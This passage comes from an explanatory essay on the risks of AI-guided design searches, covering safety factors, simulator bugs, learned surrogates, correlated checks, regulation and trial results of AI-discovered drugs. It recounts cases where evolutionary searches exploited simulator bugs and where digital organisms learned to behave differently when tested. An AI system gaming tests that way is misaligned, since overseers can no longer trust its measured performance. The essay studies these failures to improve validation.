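The design almost never broke a limit unless the optimizer had pushed it right up to that limit. In the last row, the optimizer accounted for the uncertainties while designing. The resulting design was nearly as reliable as the one with the largest margin and gave up a third as much working life. But each step took about 100 times as long, and the calculation could include only the uncertainties that the engineers had listed.

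In aviation, the factor of safety provides the margin. Suppose the model's strength errors have a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the optimizer thins the bracket until its predicted strength exactly equals ultimate load, which is 1.5 times limit load. Half of such brackets would fail a test at ultimate load. But a bracket would fail at limit load only if its actual strength were at least a third below the prediction, which would be true of about one in 2,300. If the standard deviation were 20 percent, about one in 20 would fail at limit load.

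The factor is 1.5 in both cases, however large the model's errors are. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) says that safety factors typically make designs overly conservative, but can also leave them unreliable because they ignore the distribution of the uncertainty. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) shows both problems in a simple bar under tension, designed with a standard conservative value for the material's strength. The bar was safer than it needed to be when the target was a 1 percent chance of failure, but when the target was one in ten million, the real chance was orders of magnitude higher.

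An AI search can combine this problem with the optimizer's curse. Suppose it generates 1,000 lattices of equal weight, whose true strengths vary by 10 percent, and picks the one with the highest predicted strength. If an average lattice has a strength of 100, the winner has a predicted strength of 146 and a true strength of 123. The optimizer then thins it until its predicted strength is 1.5 times limit load, so its true strength is only about 1.26 times limit load. The bracket would probably be safe in normal service, but it would almost certainly fail the test at ultimate load, instead of having an even chance of passing.

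### Bugs in simulators

Bugs that affect only strange designs can give a simulator heavy-tailed errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to designs and keep the ones that score best.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that swam. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and its errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts, gaining energy from these errors and swimming unrealistically fast. In a later project on soft robots, the simulator took longer time steps for smaller bodies. The search produced tiny robots whose lower cells sank into the floor between steps. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which moved the robots along.

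In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The algorithm almost immediately produced solutions that scored as nearly perfect. They created forces so large that the number overflowed and the computer recorded zero, which counted as no stress on the airplane or pilot, although the stress on a real airplane would have been enormous.

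In another project, physicists wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms and had a well-vetted model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next search's result broke another law of physics. They then ended the collaboration.

These are 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions, so they don't show how often a search finds a bug. The early simulators were also crude compared with the software that aircraft makers use, and energy checks like Euro NCAP's would probably have caught the swimmers. But good software has weaknesses too. In the first section, a coarse mesh of simple elements made a bending bar look too stiff. If a company searched thousands of lattices with such a mesh, it would tend to choose the ones whose stiffness the mesh overstated most.

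### Learned models

Learned models have no physical equations that could break down, but they become unreliable away from their training data. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) is a set of eight tasks in which an algorithm has to propose a better design using only a fixed set of past measurements. One task is to find a superconductor that works at a higher temperature, given data on 21,263 materials. The obvious method is to train a model on the data and search for the design it rates highest. Trabucco and colleagues explain that this generally leads to designs that are unlike the data and that the model rates too highly. Staying close to the data avoids the problem, but the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data or beyond it.

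Many algorithms found designs better than any in the data, and simple methods did comparatively well, so the problem doesn't always ruin the result. However, nobody made the proposed superconductors, and their scores come from another learned model, so a material that both models wrongly rated highly would count as a success.

Newer studies have examined co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, which predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places about 81 percent of molecules correctly, compared with 38 percent for an earlier learned model. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four such models on a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use for energy. They replaced every amino acid in the binding site with glycine, the smallest one, which removes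 most of what holds ATP in place. All four models still put ATP there. When they instead filled the site with bulky amino acids, some predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

They repeated these changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. More than half of the molecules that it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position after the binding site was gone. High confidence scores helped little, since the molecule still kept its position in 42 to 52 percent of complexes with a confidence above 80, depending on the change.

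Nobody made the altered proteins in these tests to confirm that they no longer bind, although some of the changes were so drastic that binding is hard to imagine. The researchers also chose the changes themselves, so the study doesn't show that a search would arrive at such proteins. But if a model's score barely falls when binding becomes impossible, the score does little to steer a search away from proteins that don't bind. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) reports that ranking designs by such scores often puts false positives near the top.

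Researchers are looking for ways to tell which predictions to trust. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy strongly depends on similarity to the training data. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) tested another indicator, agreement among predicted structures, in seven models. Either measure can help screen out bad predictions. But if a company's search maximizes a score that includes agreement, it may find designs on which the predictions agree and are all wrong.

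### Wider intervals for designed proteins

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate the uncertainty of a prediction when a search has chosen the design. It builds on an existing method, conformal prediction. For example, a laboratory might measure 100 proteins that the model has not seen and compare the results with the predictions. If more than 90 of the errors are below 0.2, the next protein's measurement should be within 0.2 of its prediction about 90 percent of the time. Conformal prediction works for any model, but only if the next protein comes from the same source as the 100.

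A protein chosen by a search does not come from the same source as the measured proteins, so Fannjiang and colleagues weight each measurement by how much likelier the search is to propose that protein than the original source was. Suppose that 95 of the 100 measured proteins are ordinary, with errors up to 0.2, and five are unusual, with errors up to 1.0. If half of the search's proposals are unusual, the five get half of the weight, and the interval widens from 0.2 to 1.0 either way. If all the proposals are unusual, the other 95 measurements get no weight. Five measurements are too few for a 90 percent interval, because a sixth protein would have a one-in-six chance of having the largest error, so the interval becomes infinite.

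The model that guided the search may also have been trained on the measured proteins. To account for this, the full method recalculates what the search would have proposed with each measurement left out in turn.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein that a laboratory had already measured. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, they trained a model on 96 to 384 variants and used it to design a new one. The intervals contained the measured brightness about 90 percent of the time, as intended. When they made the search favor high predictions more strongly, the designs became brighter and the intervals wider. With little training data and a strong preference for high predictions, many intervals covered the whole range of brightness in the data, so the prediction was useless. In a second test, on the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy,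 more than 17 percent of designs had infinite intervals when that preference was strongest.

The researchers suggest using these results to decide how greedy a search should be. For one color of fluorescence, the lower end of the interval became less likely to beat a natural protein once the search passed a moderate level of greediness, even though predicted brightness kept rising.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

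- The training data are independent samples from one source.
- The relation between a protein's sequence and its properties stays the same.
- The company knows, or can estimate, how likely the source and the search were to produce each protein.
- The search proposes only proteins that the original source could also have produced.

The last assumption rules out any kind of lattice or solvent that was never in the data. The guarantee also holds only on average over many designs, not for each one. If a company generates 1,000 designs and picks the one with the best interval, it has selected again, and the 90 percent no longer applies to the design it picked.

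### Engineers have always optimized against models

Engineers chose designs by calculation long before AI, and most bridges and airplanes work well. The optimizer's curse applied to those choices too. An engineer who uses the model in the first example to compare ten designs should expect the one with the best predicted result to be 1.1 worse than predicted.

This has worked partly because engineers usually compared variants of one design. If a formula overestimates the strength of every variant by 8 percent, the error doesn't affect which one wins, and a single test reveals it. Very different shapes or molecules are more likely to have different errors, which the search then selects for. Engineers also tested the final product, as Airbus did with the A380 wing, and rejected designs that looked absurd. According to Lehman and colleagues, one evolutionary search produced an excellent optical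 system with a lens more than 20 meters thick, which no engineer would build. Proteins are harder to screen by appearance, because one that doesn't bind can look just like one that does.

The objection therefore holds when the search stays close to tested designs, the model's errors are well understood and a physical test comes at the end. Using AI to examine more candidates then changes little, because the model's error on the candidate it selects grows slowly with the number examined. The objection doesn't hold if the search ranges widely and the company wants to skip the final test.

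### Testing between rounds

The other common reply is that companies make the best candidates, measure them, add the results to the model's training data, and search again. This reply is strong for properties that a laboratory can measure quickly. In the first example, a company that made the top ten of the 1,000 candidates, measured them accurately and kept the best would get a true quality of about 3.0 instead of 2.3, and would know the real figure. Testing can also help correct simulators. After Sims fixed the bugs, his creatures evolved other ways to move that obeyed the laws of physics.

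The carbon project shows that fixing one error can expose the next. The updated model also makes a new selection in the last round, so the winner of that round needs its own test. If the tests are noisy, the company should test the winner again, because the best of ten noisy measurements is also likely to be too high.

A test that never changes can become a target. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant separately, always with the same inputs, and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they received those inputs, and so passed. When Ofria randomized the inputs, some organisms still passed by replicating faster only part of the time, so he had to track replication rates along each lineage instead. Hidden validation cases like Euro NCAP's are a similar partial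 defense.

Testing between rounds also corrects only the predictions that are tested. A company could measure within days how well each solvent dissolves a coating, and its model of that property would improve with every round. If nobody tests whether the solvents cause cancer, the toxicity model does not improve, while the search keeps moving toward solvents that the model rates as safe.

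## Independence of the designer and the judge

A company that uses one model to search for a new solvent may offer a second model's prediction of whether the solvent causes cancer instead of testing it. That prediction is weaker evidence if the second model was trained on the same measurements as the first or uses the same method. In either case, it probably makes many of the same mistakes, and the search has already favored candidates that benefit from them.

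Sometimes the model that guides the design also judges the result. *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model–Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) describes a system for designing cars that do less harm to pedestrians' legs. An evolutionary search proposes designs, and a learned model predicts the injuries each would cause. These predictions both steer the search and score its results. On average, the model accounts for 87 percent of the variation in the injury measures. The system also gives conformal prediction intervals, but standard conformal intervals lose their coverage guarantee once a search has chosen the design.

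### How a surrogate replaces a simulation

A finite-element crash simulation calculates the forces between many thousands of small elements at each tiny time step. To build a learned surrogate, engineers run the simulation on many variants of a design and train a neural network to reproduce the results.

In *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention*, Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict what happens to a car's structure when it slides sideways into a pole. The researchers, from the carmaker SEAT and the testing company IDIADA, ran 200 simulations and trained on 150. They varied eight quantities, such as sill thickness and where the pole hits. The network takes the positions and velocities of about 280,000 points on the structure, predicts their accelerations, moves them 5 milliseconds ahead, and repeats this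 until the crash ends. This takes 2.6 seconds, compared with about 15 minutes for each simulation of their reduced car model and 10 to 15 hours for a full industrial simulation.

Airflow surrogates predict the pressure and friction on a car's surface directly from its shape, and engineers add these up to get the drag. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 likewise make their predictions without calculating how the molecules move.

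Crash simulations and learned surrogates make different kinds of errors. A simulation applies the same laws of motion to a car nobody has simulated before, and an engineer can refine the mesh to see whether the answer changes. A surrogate's accuracy depends on its training examples, and refining a mesh won't reveal gaps in them. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (Nabian, Chavare and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA and General Motors, rates simulation as highly flexible for unfamiliar cases and learned models as inflexible, because they need retraining.

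A surrogate also inherits the errors of the simulation it is trained on. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) checked the software behind its training data against a physical crash test. The software overestimated the peak force on the barrier by about 15 percent, and its peak force was within about 7 percent of a leading commercial program's. If both comparisons used the same measure, the commercial program was also too high, by at least 7 percent, and the agreement between the programs partly reflected a shared error.

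### Accuracy inside and outside the training range

The best surrogate for the pole crash misplaced points on the structure by 3.2 millimeters on average within its training range. Elrefaie and colleagues found larger errors for whole vehicles. Their best model's displacement error on simulations held back from training was about 9 percent for two passenger cars and 17 percent for a pickup truck, for which they had only 56 training runs.

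A surrogate with a small average error can still be wrong about the measurement that matters most. Curtosi and colleagues also measured survival space, the distance left between the pillar beside the door and the tunnel in the middle of the car. One version of their surrogate, which did not model contact between parts, misplaced points by 14 millimeters on average but overestimated the survival space by 46 millimeters. The most accurate version underestimated it by 4 millimeters on average, which is the safe direction, with a standard deviation of 10. If those errors are normally distributed, it would still overestimate the space in about one design in three.

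The pole study did not test designs outside the training range. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, did so for airflow. They took five surrogates trained on one family of sedans and applied them to four other collections of simulated shapes. These are the errors of the surrogate that did best on the original family, for three of the collections:

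| Shapes | Typical distance to nearest training shape (body lengths) | Pressure error | Drag error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, held back from training | 0.018 | 4 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Other road cars | 0.020 | 127 percent | 50 percent |
| Sport utility vehicles | 0.022 | 85 percent | 199 percent |
| Simplified test bodies | 0.036 | 99 percent | 87 percent |

In nine of the 20 combinations of surrogate and collection, the surrogate's error was above 100 percent, which is the error from predicting zero pressure everywhere. The other road cars were barely further from the training shapes than the held-back sedans, so similarity of shape was a poor guide to the error. The collections also differ in scale, wind speed and simulation software, which a company would have missed if it had defined its model's domain by shape alone. The study can't separate these causes.

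A surrogate's accuracy on pressure is not a reliable guide to its accuracy on drag either. The researchers retrained another surrogate on ten simulations of the sport utility vehicles and compared it with a model trained from scratch on the same ten. The retrained surrogate had lower pressure and friction errors, but its drag error was nearly three times as high. *CarBench* (2025) compares eleven surrogates on surface pressure and leaves drag and lift for later.

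An earlier validation may also no longer hold after retraining. When the surrogate in the table was retrained on the same ten simulations, its pressure error on sport utility vehicles fell from 85 to 8 percent, but its error on the original sedans rose from 4 to 24 percent. Mixing old simulations into the retraining kept the sedan error at 6 percent.

More encouragingly, *Rigid-Deformation Decomposition AI Framework for 3D Spatio-Temporal Prediction of Vehicle Collision Dynamics* (2025) describes a crash model that remained fairly stable at 90 and 108 kilometers per hour, beyond the speeds in its training data. Extrapolating a single familiar quantity, such as speed, is probably easier for a model than predicting how a new type of car will crash.

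### Two checks with the same blind spot

Suppose that two models each miss one dangerous flaw in ten. The chance that both miss the same flaw is

$$P = p^2 + \rho \, p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is each model's miss rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If the models are independent, $\rho$ is zero and both miss 1 flaw in 100. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 in 100.

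| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both models miss | Share of the first model's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.25 | 3.3 percent | 33 percent |
| 0.5 | 5.5 percent | 55 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent | 100 percent |

The last column matters most for AI-designed artifacts. A search keeps only candidates that the design model rates highly, so the design model has already missed the flaws in any bad candidate that reaches the judge. An independent judge would reject nine in ten of these candidates, while the judge with a correlation of 0.5 would reject fewer than half.

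An independent check that misses half of all flaws would leave 5 in 100 undetected, slightly fewer than the correlated check that misses only a tenth. A company may therefore gain more from a crude check that uses different evidence than from a refined one that uses the same data.

A physics simulation is only partly independent of a surrogate trained on it. It can catch places where the surrogate departs from the simulation, but not errors the surrogate learned from it. If half of the variance in the surrogate's errors comes from the simulation, the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.71. If those errors are normally distributed and each model misses one flaw in ten, both would miss about 4.7 flaws in 100.

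Engineers often train several copies of a surrogate and treat disagreement among them as a warning. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) reports a test of ten copies trained on the same 85 simulations of a bumper beam, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Nine of them had nearly identical errors, about 2.5 percent. A band of two standard deviations around the average of the ten should contain the simulated value about 95 percent of the time, but contained it only 42 percent of the time. In one test run, the band was 2.4 millimeters wide and contained the value 5 percent of the time, because the copies made similar errors in the same direction. The band contained the value more often in runs where the tenth copy, which had trained badly, disagreed with the rest.

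Another method, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, gave wider bands that always contained the simulated value, though its predictions were less accurate. The study covers five test runs and one point on the beam, so the percentages are rough. More copies would probably not have helped, because they would have been trained on the same 85 simulations.

### Structure predictors trained on the same proteins

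Most co-folding models were trained on the same public archive of measured protein structures. AlphaFold 3 was trained on structures released up to September 2021, and Boltz-2, a newer co-folding model, on those released up to June 2023.

The structure predictors have similar weaknesses. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, the accuracy of all four predictors depended to a comparable degree on how closely the test cases resembled their training data. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* found that Boltz-2 led two other predictors on a benchmark that overlapped its training data. On complexes without close relatives in that data, all three were much less accurate, and about equally so. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 both lose accuracy on drugs that bind away from a protein's main active site, according to *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L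 for Allosteric Kinase Docking*. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that the two are about equally accurate at predicting how mutations change a protein's shape.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two models fail on the same molecules. *Pearl* (2025) gives more direct evidence in five cases comparing its predictor, also called Pearl, with Boltz-2. In three, Pearl was right and Boltz-2 was wrong. In the other two, both put the drug into the wrong protein pocket, one more common in the training data, which is a plausible cause of the shared mistake. The cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem in language models, whose errors coincide more often when the models are more accurate or share a developer or base architecture.

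A designer can also learn directly from the judge's predictions. Inverse folding models propose amino acid sequences that should fold into a desired shape. *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) compared models trained on AlphaFold's predicted structures with models trained on measured structures of the same proteins. The models trained on predictions did markedly worse on measured structures, although the predicted and measured shapes looked very similar. If a company used AlphaFold to check sequences from such a model, it might approve designs that match AlphaFold's biases better than they match how real proteins fold.

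The benchmarks may not be independent either. *Cross-docking and redocking reveal distinct determinants of success* reports that 56 of its 69 test complexes for one common drug target were in AlphaFold 3's training data, and Boltz-2's training data covered nearly all of its benchmark.

The best evidence in the models' favor is a test on 557 newly measured complexes of a single enzyme. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* found that three learned models each put 92 to 94 percent of the molecules in the right area, against 83 percent for a conventional docking program. Learned models can therefore be better judges than docking when the protein is familiar. We can't tell from the percentages whether the three models missed the same molecules.

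### What regulators ask of learned models

EASA has published the most detailed guidance for aviation. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. A proposed third issue, open for comment until August 12 (EASA, 2026), adds Level 3, advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent. It also adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

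Binding rules are less developed. EASA's first formal proposal, published in late 2025, sets out a general framework in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply that framework to particular areas of aviation.

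The levels describe how people and AI share work, so they fit a cockpit assistant better than a surrogate that only supplies evidence for a certificate. The second issue treats surrogates separately. Applicants should establish how accurate the original model is, and identify and reduce the uncertainty that the surrogate adds. These steps would reveal both the 15 percent error in the crash simulation and any errors the surrogate makes in copying it. They would not by themselves show whether the designer had used the same surrogate.

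For medicines, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten principles of good AI practice on January 14, 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* lists among them a risk-based approach, adherence to relevant standards and a clear context of use. The principles are broad and are not formal guidance. They apply to AI that generates or analyzes evidence in nonclinical and clinical studies, manufacturing and monitoring after approval, according to McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*.

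That list doesn't include drug discovery, so a model that picks the molecule is covered only if the company also offers its predictions as evidence, as under the FDA's draft guidance. A reviewer could ask about a model that both picks the molecule and supplies evidence under "context of use", since judging molecules that a search selected is a different task from judging ordinary ones.

### When a physical test follows

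Many engineers would say, largely correctly, that a shared model does no harm if a physical test comes afterward. The test that broke the A380 wing at 1.45 times limit load did not share the calculations' errors, whereas a second calculation built on the same assumptions would probably have passed the wing. But a physical test can still depend on the model.

An error in the surrogate can go undetected if the surrogate is also used to choose the test conditions. Suppose the surrogate for the lattice bracket underestimates how easily thin struts buckle under a sideways load. The search then thins the struts that resist sideways loads. If the company uses the same surrogate to find the worst load, it will choose a vertical one, and the bracket will pass. Someone should therefore choose at least some test conditions without the surrogate, from experience or at random, as Euro NCAP does with its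 hidden cases.

Test measurements should not depend on the surrogate model either. An engineer who can attach gauges only to the outside of a lattice bracket may use the surrogate to estimate the stress inside, and the result then includes the surrogate's error. Loading the bracket until it breaks avoids this because the breaking load is measured directly.

Repeated attempts also weaken independence. If a test passes one flawed design in ten by luck, a company that submits seven flawed designs in turn has a 52 percent chance that at least one passes. The regulator needs to know about the six earlier designs to judge the seventh.

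The dependence between the test and the training data is the hardest to notice. EPA blamed insensitive tests for some of the disagreements in its 1993 study. A model trained on results from such a test would learn to classify the missed mutagens as safe, and a search guided by that model could select more compounds like them. Running the same test on the selected compound would then repeat the mistake, so the company would need a test that works on a different principle, such as one that uses mammalian cells.

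## What happened when AI designs were made and tested

Laboratories and hospitals have now tested enough AI-designed drugs, materials and parts to compare some of the predictions with measurements. Because of the optimizer's curse, many of these designs should perform worse than predicted. How much worse depends on the field and on what the developers had to predict.

### Drugs by trial phase

New drugs go through three phases of human trials. The table compares FDA's general figures, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, with the most widely cited count for AI-discovered drugs, which Jayatunga and colleagues published in 2024.

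| Phase | Participants | Main question | Drugs in general that move on | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70 percent | 21 of 24 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | About 33 percent | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than the alternative? | 25 to 30 percent | No figure |

Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, according to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*. Only 24 had phase 1 results and ten had phase 2 results.

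The phase 1 result is probably not luck. If 24 ordinary drugs each had a 70 percent chance of success, 21 or more would succeed only about 4 times in 100. The phase 2 result could easily be luck, since 10 ordinary drugs with a 33 percent chance each would produce at least four successes about 43 times in 100.

The size of the phase 1 advantage depends on the historical success rate used for comparison. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts that rate at 40 to 65 percent, which would make the gap larger than FDA's 70 percent does. The same review reports an objection by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programs work on diseases and chemistry researchers already know well, so their drugs were less likely to cause safety problems in the first place.

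The 2024 count also grouped together new molecules, vaccines, old drugs that an AI system had matched to a new disease, and compounds aimed at a target that AI had found. An old drug may already have been through safety testing in people, so its success in phase 1 is weak evidence of AI's ability to design a safe molecule. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that much of the outcome data came from the companies themselves.

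Newer counts are larger but still include few results from later phases. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 conference abstract by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, found 117 drugs from 63 companies. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a compilation by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, studied a smaller set of programs in which it had verified the use of AI. It found that these programs succeeded in phase 2 about as often as others, and that too few had moved into phase 3 to analyze.

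IQVIA considers this good news, which is reasonable. If AI were only pushing weak drugs through phase 1, those drugs would fail more often in phase 2, and they don't. But the gain is limited. Of 100 ordinary drugs, about 70 reach phase 2 and 23 pass it. If 88 reached phase 2 and a third of them passed, there would be 29 successes instead of 23, but also 59 phase 2 failures instead of 47.

### Rentosertib

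Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the clearest cases of a drug that AI discovered. The company's software picked both the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs scar and gradually lose capacity.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the phase 2a trial. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to 12 weeks of either a placebo or the drug at 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, or 60 milligrams once a day. Patients could keep taking their standard medicines. The primary endpoint was safety, measured as the share of patients with at least one adverse event.

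A secondary result attracted the attention: forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rise was 10.9 to 185.9, which excludes zero. But the drug's effect is the difference between the two groups, about 119 milliliters. If the placebo group's results varied as widely as the treated group's, the margin of error on that difference is about 124 milliliters, so the true effect could be zero.

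The headline figure may also be too high, because it comes from the best of three schedules and the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the effect. Only 67 percent of patients on that schedule completed treatment, compared with 88 percent on placebo. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. The researchers wrote that serious side effects from treatment were rare and about equally common across the groups, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

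Insilico has moved on to a phase 3 trial and plans to enroll about 320 patients for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose on September 9, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026).

### Zasocitinib and the question of approval

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill discovered by the biotech company Nimbus and now being developed by Takeda, is much further along. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. In Takeda's phase 3 trials, 52 to 61 percent of patients reached PASI 90, a 90 percent improvement on the standard psoriasis score, according to AJMC (2026). About 25 to 33 percent had completely clear skin, and more than 90 percent of responders kept the benefit through week 60.

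Takeda also tested zasocitinib against Sotyktu, a TYK2 blocker that Bristol Myers Squibb launched in 2022. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported in June that zasocitinib did better. After 16 weeks, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14 percent on Sotyktu, and patients tolerated the two drugs about equally well (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

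Both drugs act on the same target, so the difference must come mainly from the molecule and its dose, which computational chemistry can improve. But the trial did not test whether AI can pick a good target, because Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis.

People disagree about whether zasocitinib is an AI drug, because Nimbus used physics-based simulation together with machine learning and there is no agreed standard for the label. If it counts, the first approval of an AI drug could come in mid-March 2027, when FDA expects to decide on it. IntuitionLabs describes rentosertib as the most advanced AI drug, and that drug's phase 3 trial has barely begun.

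Under either definition, the FDA had not approved an AI-discovered drug by December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, last checked on November 18, lists none. In 2022 South Korea did approve a COVID-19 vaccine that relied on older computational methods. The vaccine, SKYCovione, is built on a protein particle that University of Washington researchers designed mostly with physics-based software.

A late-stage trial by Moderna and Merck tests a method of choosing targets, not a single design. An algorithm picks targets from each patient's tumor, and the companies make a separate treatment for each person. A trial like this can provide evidence for a design procedure in a way that a trial of one molecule in 71 patients can't. Merck announced that the trial met its goal of keeping patients free of recurrence for longer. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, mention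 it as perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, though they see it as decision-making for individuals, not wholesale drug development.

### Drugs that failed

BenevolentAI used AI to pick the target for BEN-2293, a cream for eczema. The company tested it on 91 adults for 28 days. In April 2023 it reported that the cream was safe but had missed its goals for both itch and inflammation.

Verge Genomics used its AI platform to find VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In a small early trial, levels of neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, rose, though the drug should have lowered them. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists VRG50635 among the field's high-profile setbacks.

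REC-994, from Recursion, shows why early signals like rentosertib's call for caution. In its phase 2 trial, half of the patients on the high dose had smaller brain lesions, compared with 28 percent on placebo. Recursion still dropped the drug in May 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, describes the drug's efficacy as limited.

Failures also happen in phase 1, where AI-discovered drugs have done best. Schrödinger, a company known for computational chemistry, stopped work on SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients. DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, took less than a year of exploratory research. Its developer dropped it after it did not meet the study's criteria in phase 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes its safety profile as favorable and says that decisions like this often involve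 business reasons. Outsiders can't tell whether the trial results or business reasons explain the decision, so it is hard to say whether DSP-1181 should count against the AI system that designed it.

### A molecule that binds is not yet a medicine

Most of these programs used AI to predict that a molecule would attach to a target, or that a target was involved in a disease. To work as a medicine, the molecule must also dissolve, reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts without being broken down too quickly by the liver, avoid acting on other proteins, and improve the patient's condition.

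*AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) notes that public databases hold more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but there are only thousands of marketed drugs. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a journal article Shaywitz co-wrote with Bender, calls the evidence of clinical impact disappointingly limited.

The phases of a clinical trial roughly separate predictions about the molecule from predictions about its target. Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as how toxic it is and how long it stays in the blood. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains. Chemists have plenty of data on how molecules behave, and AI-discovered drugs do well in phase 1. There is much less data on which targets matter in human disease, and in phase 2 AI-discovered drugs do about as well as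 others.

The division isn't perfect, because a drug can fail in phase 2 for reasons other than a bad target, such as not reaching enough of the target or being tested in a badly designed trial. But bad targets seem to explain many of the failures. Companies crowd around targets they already trust. Shaywitz reports a figure from Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro, that about a quarter of all drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved only 37 targets.

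Feedback is also much slower for the harder prediction. Measuring binding takes days, but finding out whether rentosertib slows lung scarring will take 52 weeks per patient and will give only one result for one target.

### Designed proteins

Tests of designed proteins are easier to interpret, because researchers often design these proteins only to stick to a chosen target. A laboratory can make a hundred of these binders and measure them all.

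Success rates for designed protein binders have risen quickly. In 2022 Longxing Cao, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington designed binders with physics-based software. They screened 15,000 to 100,000 designs per target, and typically well under 1 percent worked. In 2023 the same laboratory published RFdiffusion, a generative model for protein structures. The researchers made 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19 percent worked.

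BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, did better still, with success rates of 10 to 100 percent across 12 targets and an average of about 46 percent. It uses one version of AlphaFold to create designs and another, trained only on single proteins, to check them, which makes the check somewhat more independent. Researchers then run laboratory tests on the designs that pass.

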